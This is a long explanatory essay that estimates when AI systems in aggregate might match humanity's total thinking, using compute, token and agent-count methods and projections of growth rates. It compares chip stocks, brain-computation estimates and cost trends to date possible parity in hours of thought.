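# Could AI match all of humanity's thinking, and what would follow if its intelligence kept doubling?

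## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does mental work, such as answering questions, writing programs and proving theorems. Most leading systems are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and other data and then produce new text piece by piece. Anyone with enough computer chips can run many copies of a model at once, so some researchers and company heads expect the world's AI systems to do as much thinking in total as all the world's people. Some also expect AI to take over the work of improving AI, so that its ability keeps doubling, perhaps faster each time. This runaway improvement is usually called an intelligence explosion, and the mathematician I. J. Good published an early argument for it in 1965.

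Whether AI could match humanity's thinking and how fast its ability would grow are separate questions. Aggregate parity is the level at which all AI systems together match the thinking work of all people together in amount, quality and breadth. A doubling sequence is a series of doublings of some measure of AI ability, with the time each one takes, so it describes a rate of change. The level does not determine the rate. If AI reached parity tomorrow and then grew by 4% a year, the rate that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives for the number of human researchers, the next doubling would take almost 18 years. An AI workforce that started at a hundredth of parity and doubled every year would pass parity in under seven years.

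MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a path that connects the two questions. They imagine AI growing from the equivalent of 100,000 expert human researchers past the world's roughly ten million working researchers, and then past all 8 billion living people. Overtaking the researchers takes just under seven doublings, and overtaking everyone takes a little over sixteen. The whole path takes about sixteen years if each doubling lasts a year, and less than a year and a half if each lasts a month. Their term "parity" is narrower than aggregate parity because it covers only research work.

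In December 2026 AI is widely used, and the best systems do some work that very few people could do. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October that its Gemini assistant had passed a billion monthly users, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), reports that AI, in its most expensive runs, has constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system. The study describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to match an ordinary person in every respect. For example, models still make things up, and none can write novels as good as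 those of the best human writers, as Marcus (2026) notes in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*.

### Four meanings of humanity's cognitive output

To say that AI matches humanity, one has to say what humanity produces when it thinks, and there are at least four candidates.

The simplest measure is hours of thought. If 8.3 billion people are awake for sixteen hours a day, they log about 133 billion hours daily, though this counts an hour of daydreaming the same as an hour of surgery. Another possible measure is how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to do the same work as human brains. This allows a direct comparison with chips, but it leaves out how well brains and chips use their operations. By one rough measure in MacAskill and Moorhouse, language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does.

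Economic value is what mental work is worth to those who pay for it, and it depends on whose prices one uses. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold each year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The work would then be worth almost nothing at its market price, but as much as ever at the salaries of the people who could have done it. The last candidate is new knowledge, meaning proofs, designs and discoveries that nobody had before. If a million copies of a program all reach the same result, they add only one piece of knowledge, even though they have used a million times as many hours as one copy.

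A count of words shows how much these can differ. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a word averages about 1.33 tokens. The AI commentator Alan D. Thompson (2026) estimates that all people together speak and write about 176 trillion tokens a day. The spoken part of his estimate rests on good evidence. *Are women really not more talkative than men*, a study of 2,197 people who wore recorders, found averages of 11,950 words a day for men and 13,349 for women, though individuals ranged from under 100 to over 120,000. The 3,000 words that Thompson adds for writing are a guess.

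In February 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, estimated that his company generated about 100 billion words a day, or 0.1% of the 100 trillion that all people generate (quoted in Interconnects, *People use AI more than you think*). By May 2026 Google alone was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 107 trillion a day, according to its chief executive, Pichai (2026, *I/O 2026*). That total includes text that the models read as well as text they write. Where a company reports only a total, Thompson assumes that three quarters of it is reading. On that assumption, Google's models wrote about 27 trillion tokens a day. Thompson projected in February 2026 that the output of all AI models would pass the human total by June, assuming it grows tenfold each year.

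If AI's output of words had passed humanity's, AI would have caught up in hours of thought, using words as a stand-in for hours. But much of its text summarizes search results, emails and documents that people had already written, so it adds little new knowledge, and nobody would pay as much for it as for all the world's mental work. Even the match in hours is doubtful, because the AI total includes the working notes that many models write before they answer, which by Thompson's figures multiply the tokens per query by 10 to 40, while the human total leaves out silent thinking.

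A system can also add a great deal of knowledge while having a narrow range of abilities. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, which MacAskill and Moorhouse compare to millions of researcher-years of laboratory work, but it can do nothing outside one corner of biology. Aggregate parity therefore has to include breadth. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper, argues more generally that excellence at one type of task is no reason to assume wide ability.

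### One person, a large organisation, everyone

Forecasts often slide between three comparisons: AI against any single person, AI against a large organised group, and AI against all people at once.

Even comparing AI with one person requires choosing which person. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes using a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would do the same tasks as the machine under the same conditions. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) objects to such single baselines because the meaning of "human level" then depends on the test and who took it. It proposes a separate scale for each ability, with levels based on the share of all people who would succeed. Nearly everyone would succeed at level 0, and the share would fall by a fixed factor with each level. If that factor were ten, one person in 100,000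 would succeed at level 5.

Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system about as capable as the median person on most mental tasks. An "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) has to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They expect an ASI to do better in a tenth of that time or less. Without the 2010 limit, the experts could use future tools to build an ASI and hand the problem to it.

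This standard requires very good thinking but relatively little of it. Thirty thousand experts working for ten years put in 300,000 person-years. The world's ten million researchers work that much every eleven days, and the 8.3 billion people alive live through that much time every nineteen minutes. A single ASI could therefore outdo any research institute on any given problem and still fall far short of the total volume of human thinking. The total volume of AI thinking would depend on how many such systems could run at once.

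*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) also places superintelligence above groups of experts, and proposes a statistical test for it. For each family of tasks, the test divides the AI's average lead over the experts by the standard error of that lead, a measure of how far chance alone could move it. The result must pass a threshold, such as 2, in every family. This test can show that a lead is real, but not that it is large. If the gaps between AI and experts on single tasks vary by about 10 points, then with 10,000 tasks the standard error is 0.1, and a lead of 0.2 points is enough. The definition also requires the system's self-improvement to be speeding up, so it combines a level of ability with a rate of improvement, and would exclude a system that outperformed every group of experts but had stopped improving.

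The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier given groups a central place in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster, and a quality superintelligence does things that human minds in practice cannot. The forum entry *Collective superintelligence* defines the third form as "a system composed of a large number of smaller intellects" whose performance across many general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* treats companies as strong cases of collective intelligence, but they do not qualify as superintelligences because Bostrom reserves that term for systems far beyond any present human group.

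A collective works best on tasks that split into parts its members can do side by side. The summary's author gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. Adding members and organising them better can both improve a collective, so headcount alone does not determine what it can do.

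Matching all humans together is the vaguest of the three comparisons, as Elon Musk's public forecasts show. In April 2024 Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, and that total "sentient compute" would exceed that of all humans within five years. Marcus, who quotes the forecast, notes that the first part did not come true. In July 2026 Musk told *The Economist* that AI would exceed humanity's total intelligence in about five years. Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he meant knowledge, behaviour, culture and anything else that belongs to human intelligence. Between the two forecasts, the date had moved from 2029 to 2031, and the quantity had changed from computation to something much wider and harder to measure.

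### Compute, efficiency and growth

Compute means computing power, or an amount of calculation. An amount of calculation is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Training creates a model through a long calculation that adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs improve. MacAskill and Moorhouse give about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for training OpenAI's GPT-3 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, nearly seventy times as much. Inference means running the finished model, which uses compute every time. Experimental compute is the compute developers use to test research ideas.

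The same chips can serve all three purposes, so the chips used to train a model can then run copies of it as AI workers. Suppose a model takes 1,000 units of compute to train, on chips that supply 10 units a day. Training takes 100 days. If one copy needs 1 unit for a day's work, the same chips can then run ten copies at once.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability or useful work software gets from a unit of compute. Researchers can track it by measuring how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Genewein and colleagues cite AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. The compute needed to train a model to AlexNet's standard has since fallen about threefold a year, so training that took 90 units would take 30 after one year and 10 after two. In the imaginary case above, a threefold gain in the efficiency of inference would increase the ten copies to thirty,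 and doubling the number of chips as well would increase them to sixty. Researchers call the product of the two gains, here sixfold, growth in effective compute.

Ability does not necessarily grow in proportion to effective compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a test score, exponential growth in compute raises the score only linearly. One can double the number of copies of a mind or the speed at which they run, but *Superintelligence 5* observes that there is no obvious way to multiply a mind's quality by a factor. Talk of repeated doubling is therefore meaningful only if one specifies what is doubling.

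Growth comes in three basic shapes. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period, so the doubling time stays constant. In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. The best-known case is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity. In the table, all three start at 1 and reach 2 after a year.

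| Years elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 1.75 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 1.99 | 2.99 | 3.97 | 200 |

The hyperbolic column follows the formula x = 1/(1 − t/2), where t is the time in years. The first doubling takes 12 months, the next six, the next three, and so on. These times add up to 24 months, so x passes every finite number before two years are over. This is singular growth, the mathematical source of the word "singularity". Shrinking doubling times do not always produce singular growth. If successive doublings take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, and so on as 12 divided by 1, 2, 3 and 4, their sum grows without limit, and x stays finite at every date.

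No physical quantity becomes infinite. Genewein and colleagues point out that in finite systems, friction and limits usually slow growth long before the singular date, bending the curve into an S. They say nobody yet knows where the curve would bend for AI that improves AI.

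## How many human-equivalent workers today's chips could run

In the example above, chips that supplied 10 units of compute a day could run ten AI workers because each worker needed 1 unit. The same division works for a company or for the whole world:

number of AI workers = compute available for inference ÷ compute needed per worker

Researchers know the top of this fraction fairly well, because a few companies design nearly all AI chips and analysts can follow their sales. The bottom is harder to estimate, because there is no natural way to equate chips with people. One approach estimates how much arithmetic a brain does, and another estimates how many tokens are equivalent to a person's day of thinking. A third uses agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. It treats an hour of an agent's time as equal to an hour of a person's and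 estimates how many agents the chips can serve at once.

### Computation in brains

The usual estimate of the brain's computing power comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which compares four methods and draws on consultations with more than 30 experts. The most direct method counts signals between nerve cells. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes a signal to another. Each synapse receives a signal on average between once a second and once every ten seconds, so the brain handles 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Another method uses the brain's power supply of about 20 watts and the minimum energy physically needed to erase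 one bit of information to calculate a ceiling of around 10²¹ FLOP per second.

In the summary published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is, more likely than not, enough to perform tasks as well as the brain. He saw a less than 10% chance that this takes more than 10²¹ FLOP per second.

The research group Epoch AI measures the world's chips in a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that a chip's value in this unit is its peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) divided by the H100's rate, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵ per second. By this measure, one H100 at full speed does the work of two brains.

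Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total chip sales up to the third quarter of 2025 at about 16 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the stock would have passed 30 million by mid-2026. That many H100-equivalents can perform 6 × 10²² operations per second. At Carlsmith's central figure, 8.3 billion brains would need 8.3 × 10²⁴, about 140 times as much. The table shows how the comparison changes across his range.

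| FLOP per second per brain | Brains that 30 million H100-equivalents could match | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 6 billion | 72% |
| 10¹⁵ | 60 million | 0.7% |
| 10¹⁷ | 600,000 | 0.007% |
| 10²¹ | 60 | almost none |

These numbers are high estimates because they assume that every chip runs at its peak rate all day and that none are used for training or experiments. Chips that serve language models usually spend much of their time waiting for data, and Epoch assumes that they reach only 5% to 30% of their peak rate.

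A deeper problem with reading the table as a count of thinkers is that Carlsmith estimated how much arithmetic would be enough with the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create. Existing software uses arithmetic very differently from a brain. By Epoch's estimate, GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in late 2025, needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP to write one token. With 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it could write about 1,700 to 10,000 tokens per second. A person thinking in words gets through about eight per second. If equal FLOP meant equal thought, GPT-5 would do a person's working day of thinking in 24 seconds to two and a half minutes.

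It might do so on some tasks, such as translation. But a brain also uses computation for seeing, moving and learning from experience, and little of that is expressed in words. Nobody has shown how much of the brain's computation a given job needs.

### Tokens in a working day

In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on tasks its models can already perform. The estimate starts from what models actually produce.

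Epoch estimated OpenAI's daily output of tokens in two ways, from its hardware and from its usage. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used about 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models for users. Allowing for idle time, those chips supplied around 10²⁵ FLOP a day, enough for 10 to 100 trillion GPT-5 tokens. For the usage estimate, Epoch started with the roughly 4 billion messages that ChatGPT sent each day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus 25% for other companies' software that calls OpenAI's models, the total was about 20 trillion tokens. Epoch combined the two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. It checked this against 35 trillion for Google's models, though that figure also counts text that the models read.

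Epoch then converted a human workday into tokens. To include silent thinking, it used a speed of thought of about 380 words per minute, which comes to 182,000 words, or about 240,000 tokens, over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

This treats a token of GPT-5's output as worth the same as a token of human thought, which is doubtful. Epoch therefore made a second conversion using tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens. An eight-hour day of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Combining the two conversions, Epoch estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

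Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, and roughly 700 times the number of people who work at the leading AI companies. The count covers only tasks that the models can do, and a job usually also includes some that they cannot do at any price, so the figure does not mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million people. For the tasks the models can do, the saving can be large. Epoch estimated that an hour's debugging would cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, while a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for the same work.

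The brain method gives a much lower answer for the same company. If a brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 10²⁵ FLOP a day can run only about 100,000 brains. (Epoch calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but the actual factor is about 70.) Part of the gap arises because the 100,000 brains run around the clock, while the digital workers work eight hours a day. Counting in eight-hour days raises the brain figure to about 350,000, which is still only a twentieth of 7 million. The rest of the gap arises because GPT-5 needs only a few hundred billion FLOP per token, which is very little compared with Carlsmith's estimate for the brain.

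Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had grown to 1.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. At the same ratio, these would support about 11 million digital workers. Applying the ratio to 30 million H100-equivalents worldwide gives about 190 million workers. This is only a rough estimate because it assumes that every owner of AI chips uses them as OpenAI did in 2025.

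A separate count, 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), found that the whole world's compute could support 6.8 million digital employees. Epoch's count of 7 million was for one company that held about 7% of the world's AI chips, so the two counts differ by more than a factor of ten in how many workers each chip can support. According to 01.me, its digital employees write code and documents 10 to 100 times as fast as people, so their output could equal that of 68 to 680 million humans. Epoch's count already includes speed, because it divides total tokens by tokens per worker. Much of the disagreement between published counts comes from whether they include speed in the definition of a worker or treat it as a separate multiplier.

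### Agents in memory

Memory often limits how many agents a chip can run, but both of these methods assume the limit is arithmetic. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, must be kept in fast memory close to the chip's processing units. So must a record of what each agent has read and written so far, which the model uses to generate every new token. An agent that has been working on a large program for hours has a long record, which takes up more memory.

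Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* divides the work into two stages. The model first reads its input and builds the record. It then writes one token at a time, which requires the chip to fetch weights and records from memory repeatedly. Each stage takes as long as its arithmetic or its data movement, whichever is slower. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes a further limit, in which memory fills up while the processing units and the memory connection still have spare capacity.

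This makes the number of agents very sensitive to memory size. Suppose a group of chips has 1,000 gigabytes of memory, the weights take up 800, and each agent's record takes up 10. The chips can hold 20 agents. With 2,000 gigabytes they could hold 120, because the weights would still take up 800.

Differences between real chips can be larger still. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. An Nvidia GB300 chip can run 57.5 agents at a time with this model, while an older H200 can run 1.4. The GB300 does 8-bit arithmetic only about two and a half times as fast as the H200, but it also has twice the memory and faster links to neighbouring chips. Because of such differences, Li (2026) argues in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*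 for an index that includes memory and the links between chips.

The number of agents a company could run depends heavily on the age of its chips. Wccftech gives 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 2,600 for the older H200. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If all of that power went to GB300s running DeepSeek's model, they could serve about 117 million agents, compared with about 5 million if it went to H200s.

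Epoch's report of 2 October 2026 applies this approach to the world. The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast kind that AI chips use, limits how many chips the industry can make. Epoch AI found that four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the 2025 supply by value, so a forecast of HBM shipments can be used to forecast AI chip production. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) converts projected HBM shipments for 2025 through 2027 into the number of GB300s, or chips of equal capacity, that manufacturers could build with them. It then multiplies that number by how many agents each chip can run, where an agent is one continuously running session of a model.

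Today's chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at once with the most capable models, according to the abstract on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, they could run about 1.9 billion. If Epoch used the benchmark figure of 57.5 agents per chip, 1.9 billion agents correspond to about 33 million GB300s, and each GB300 would run only one to five agents with the most capable models. The companies that make those models do not publish such benchmarks, so Epoch presumably estimated the number of agents from the cost of an agent-hour, which it lists among its inputs.

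An agent can run for all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40. Each agent therefore supplies the hours of 4.2 employees:

33 million × 168 ÷ 40 ≈ 140 million

171 million × 168 ÷ 40 ≈ 720 million

The lower figure is about equal to the full-time workforce of the United States, which is 135 million according to *Counting AGIs*, a forum essay on earlier estimates. Li and Bye compare the range with the roughly 100 million American knowledge workers, people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information. The world has perhaps a billion knowledge workers, a number that 01.me's percentages also imply. Frontier-model agents could thus supply 14% to 72% of the world's knowledge-work hours.

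The share is far smaller when compared with all of humanity's waking hours, which total 133 billion a day. Running nonstop, 33 to 171 million agents would add 0.8 to 4.1 billion hours a day, or 0.6% to 3% of that total. The 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents could match the working hours of 8 billion full-time employees, but that is only about a third of humanity's waking hours. Matching all those hours would take 5.5 billion agents.

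Running all of these agents would require chips that manufacturers won't finish shipping until the end of 2027, and Li and Bye warn that slow construction of data centres could delay the use of those chips. The chips already installed could probably run well under half as many agents. Owners will also keep some chips for training and research. If a fifth of the capacity went to frontier-model agents, they would work as many hours as 28 to 144 million employees.

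The agents would also need customers. Li and Bye calculate that selling a fifth of the compute at the prices AI companies now charge software developers would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless prices fall or demand grows much faster than it has, many of the agents would have nothing to do.

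### Speed, and which assumption matters most

Counting hours ignores how much work an agent does in each hour. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measures how many agents a system can serve at set speeds, including 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second for each agent. The slowest of these is more than twice the speed Epoch uses for human thought, and the fastest is more than 20 times that speed. A system can serve fewer agents when each one runs faster. This is because a chip can fetch the model's weights once and use them to write the next token for many agents together. A larger group gets more tokens from each fetch, but each agent waits longer for its next token.

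*Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected millions of copies of one model working at 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Together they would do as much thinking as 50 million people, if people think at ten words per second, as the forecast assumed. At Epoch's slower rate for human thinking, the same copies would match 79 million people.

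METR's tests suggest that a reasonable middle assumption is that an agent does an hour of human work in an hour. At 60 tokens per second, an agent writes 216,000 tokens in that time. GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do an hour of human software work, so a similar agent would do between 13 minutes and a little over two hours of such work in an hour. The rate differs for other kinds of work. According to figures that 01.me cites, agents using ordinary desktop programs need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people do for the same task, and they may be slower overall.

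The next table shows how far each assumption can change the number of workers when the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Range | Largest change in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per second per brain | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 10,000-fold |
| Model that the agents run | frontier model (low estimate) or DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58-fold |
| Chip that runs the same model | H200 or GB300 | 41-fold |
| Tokens in a human working day | 240,000 to 8 million | 33-fold |
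| Share of chips running agents | 20% to 100% | 5-fold |
| Hours per agent each week | 40 to 168 | 4.2-fold |
| World's chips in use at the end of 2025 | 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents | 1.3-fold |

The number of chips affects the estimate least, so better sales data would hardly narrow it. The assumed computing power of the brain affects it most, but only in a method that ignores how current software works. Among the methods that start from real models, the choice of model has the largest effect. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls nearly 2 billion agents an upper bound because that figure holds only if all of them run on cheap models.

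The owners of the chips can choose which model to run, but they can't choose the brain figure. The same chips can run one frontier-model agent or, at the extreme, 58 cheaper ones. The 58 may well be the better choice for sorting millions of invoices, but they may be useless for finding a proof that only the frontier model can find.

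## How fast the supply of machine thinking is growing

The earlier counts of AI workers hold only for the chips and software of a particular date. They rise as manufacturers make more chips, new chips run models better, and developers find software that needs less computation for the same task. Total growth would be the product of these three changes if each could be measured separately, but the published measurements overlap, so multiplying them gives the wrong answer.

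### What the 2026 measurements count

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) tracks the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. This total has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but the slowing is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July.

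Sales add to the stock of chips in use, but the stock can grow at a different rate from sales. Suppose yearly sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, from 1 unit to 2.5 to 6.25. The stock goes from 1 to 3.5 to 9.75, so it grows 3.5-fold, then 2.8-fold, and slowly approaches 2.5-fold growth. The real stock has followed a similar path. Epoch AI put its growth at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but in the most recent year it was 2.6-fold.

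Both figures reflect growth in the number of chips and in the computing power of each chip. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much, spending must grow about 1.7-fold a year.

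The capacity to run agents has grown faster than computing power. Li used the index that also counts memory and the links between chips, and found that this capacity rose 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit computing power rose 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. These figures cover a single year, when much better-equipped chips were replacing older ones, and Epoch expects the pace to slow.

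Neither figure includes better software, but the price of AI work reflects it. Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimate that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the cost falls to about 8% of its starting level in a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, explain that the estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates on five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. They rate the fall as four times faster than the fall in the price of DNA sequencing and 18 times faster than the fall in the price of lithium batteries.

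The most quoted price drop is much steeper than the average. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, notes that OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a PhD-level science test in January 2025. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna reached roughly the same score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less, which is a fall of roughly 80-fold a year.

Other estimates vary widely depending on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites a study by Erol and colleagues in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. Some of the fall in price comes from competition. If a company halves its price by giving up profit, customers can buy twice as much thinking for the same money, but the world's chips can't produce any more of it.

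The table shows which causes each measurement includes.

| Measurement | Change per year | More chips | Better chips | Better software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold | 2.5-fold rise | yes | arithmetic only | no |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6-fold rise | yes | yes | no |
| Price of a given test score | 13-fold fall | no | yes | yes |

Multiplying all three gives growth of 150-fold a year, but this counts the extra chips twice and the better chips three times. It is more accurate to multiply the growth in spending by the fall in price, because the amount people can buy equals what they spend divided by the price. Spending on chips grows 1.7-fold a year and the price falls 13-fold, so the supply of thinking at a fixed quality grows about 22-fold a year. This estimate is still rough, because it assumes that companies use a constant share of their chips for inference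 and that profit margins have not changed much.

### The projection of 25-fold growth

In March 2025, well before these measurements, MacAskill and Moorhouse reached a similar number by a different method in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They estimated that the compute available for inference was growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute needed to run a model of a given ability was falling about 10-fold a year. Together, these trends would let the "AI population" grow 25-fold a year.

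They took the factor of 10 mainly from prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a model that scored better on a broad test of knowledge cost about 4 cents, a 500-fold fall. They also had a theoretical reason. Effective training compute was growing about tenfold a year, and each doubling very roughly halves the cost of running a model at an ability level developers have already reached.

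The 2026 data support the projection fairly well, although it contains a small double count. Better chips raise inference compute and lower prices, so they enter both factors. Dividing out the 49% annual gain in chip performance per dollar lowers the result from 25 to about 17. Replacing the projection's tenfold price fall with the newer 13-fold figure raises it to 22.

The software factor is the weakest part of the estimate. With the two price trends from Erol and colleagues, the same calculation gives from 5-fold to 41-fold. These trends all come from tests with short, checkable answers, and nobody has shown that the cost of a month-long research project falls as quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the rate to AI that can already do nearly all research-related mental work, so they must also assume the trend will still hold when such AI exists.

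They regard 25-fold as a low estimate, partly because improvements made after a model's main training, such as better use of tools, might add another threefold gain a year, for a total of 75-fold. But the cheap models that now match old scores already benefit from such improvements, so the price trend probably includes at least some of that gain. Their more persuasive reason is that developers usually use efficiency gains to build smarter models instead of running more copies, presumably because a smarter model is worth more to them.

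The paper's best-known comparison is that AI's cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's. It divides AI's annual growth of 2,400% (a 25-fold increase) by the 4% annual growth in the number of human researchers, which gives 600. Measured by doubling time, AI labour grows about 80 times faster, because it would double roughly every two and a half months and human research labour every 18 years. The gap is so large that the main conclusion would hold despite large errors. If AI labour grew by only 24% a year, a hundredth of the estimated rate, it would still double in a little over three years.

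MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the present pace to slow. In their moderate scenario for the next decade, training compute and inference compute each grow 10,000-fold and algorithmic efficiency grows 1,000-fold. Multiplied together, these give 100-billion-fold growth over the decade, or about 12-fold a year. If AI greatly speeds up work on its own software, they estimate growth of 50-fold a year or more. In their cautious scenario for the decade after AI matches human researchers, a power limit keeps training compute from growing further, and overall growth is 5-fold a year.

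### Dating parity in hours

These rates can be used to estimate when AI would match humanity's waking hours, which would take 5.5 billion agents running nonstop. Rounding the population to 8 billion lowers that target to 5.3 billion and brings the dates forward by two weeks at most. The 5.5 billion target is 32 times the high estimate of 171 million frontier-model agents at the end of 2027, or five doublings away. A doubling takes nine months if the number of agents grows 2.5-fold a year and about five and a half months if it grows 4.6-fold.

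| Agents at the end of 2027 | Doublings needed | Time at 2.5-fold a year | Time at 4.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 billion (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 1.5 | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| 171 million (frontier models, high) | 5.0 | 3.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 33 million (frontier models, low) | 7.4 | 5.6 years | 3.4 years |

For frontier models, AI would match humanity's waking hours between the spring of 2030 and the summer of 2033. The range is narrow even though the two starting counts differ fivefold, because at these growth rates a fivefold difference changes the date by only one or two years. If owners used only a fifth of their chips for agents, the dates would be 1.8 years later at the slower rate and 1.1 years later at the faster one.

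The table leaves out improvements in software. At 22-fold growth, the supply of agents as good as those of 2027 would match waking humanity during 2029. By then most users would probably have moved to better and more expensive models, so the number of agents actually running would be lower.

All of these dates are for when AI could match people in hours of thinking, and they don't show when it could match them in quality and breadth.

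### Power, memory and local opposition

Adding more of the same chips would soon require more electricity than the world can supply. Nvidia's GB300 runs 61,400 agents per megawatt with DeepSeek's model, and at that rate the chips behind the end-of-2027 counts would draw about 31 gigawatts. Matching waking humanity with frontier-model agents would take 32 to 168 times as many of these chips, which would draw 1,000 to 5,200 gigawatts. The same number of agents running DeepSeek's model would need 90 gigawatts. The world's power stations produce about 3,500 gigawatts on average. AI now uses tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares to the consumption of New York state. The dates in the table therefore depend on chips and models that do far more work per watt.

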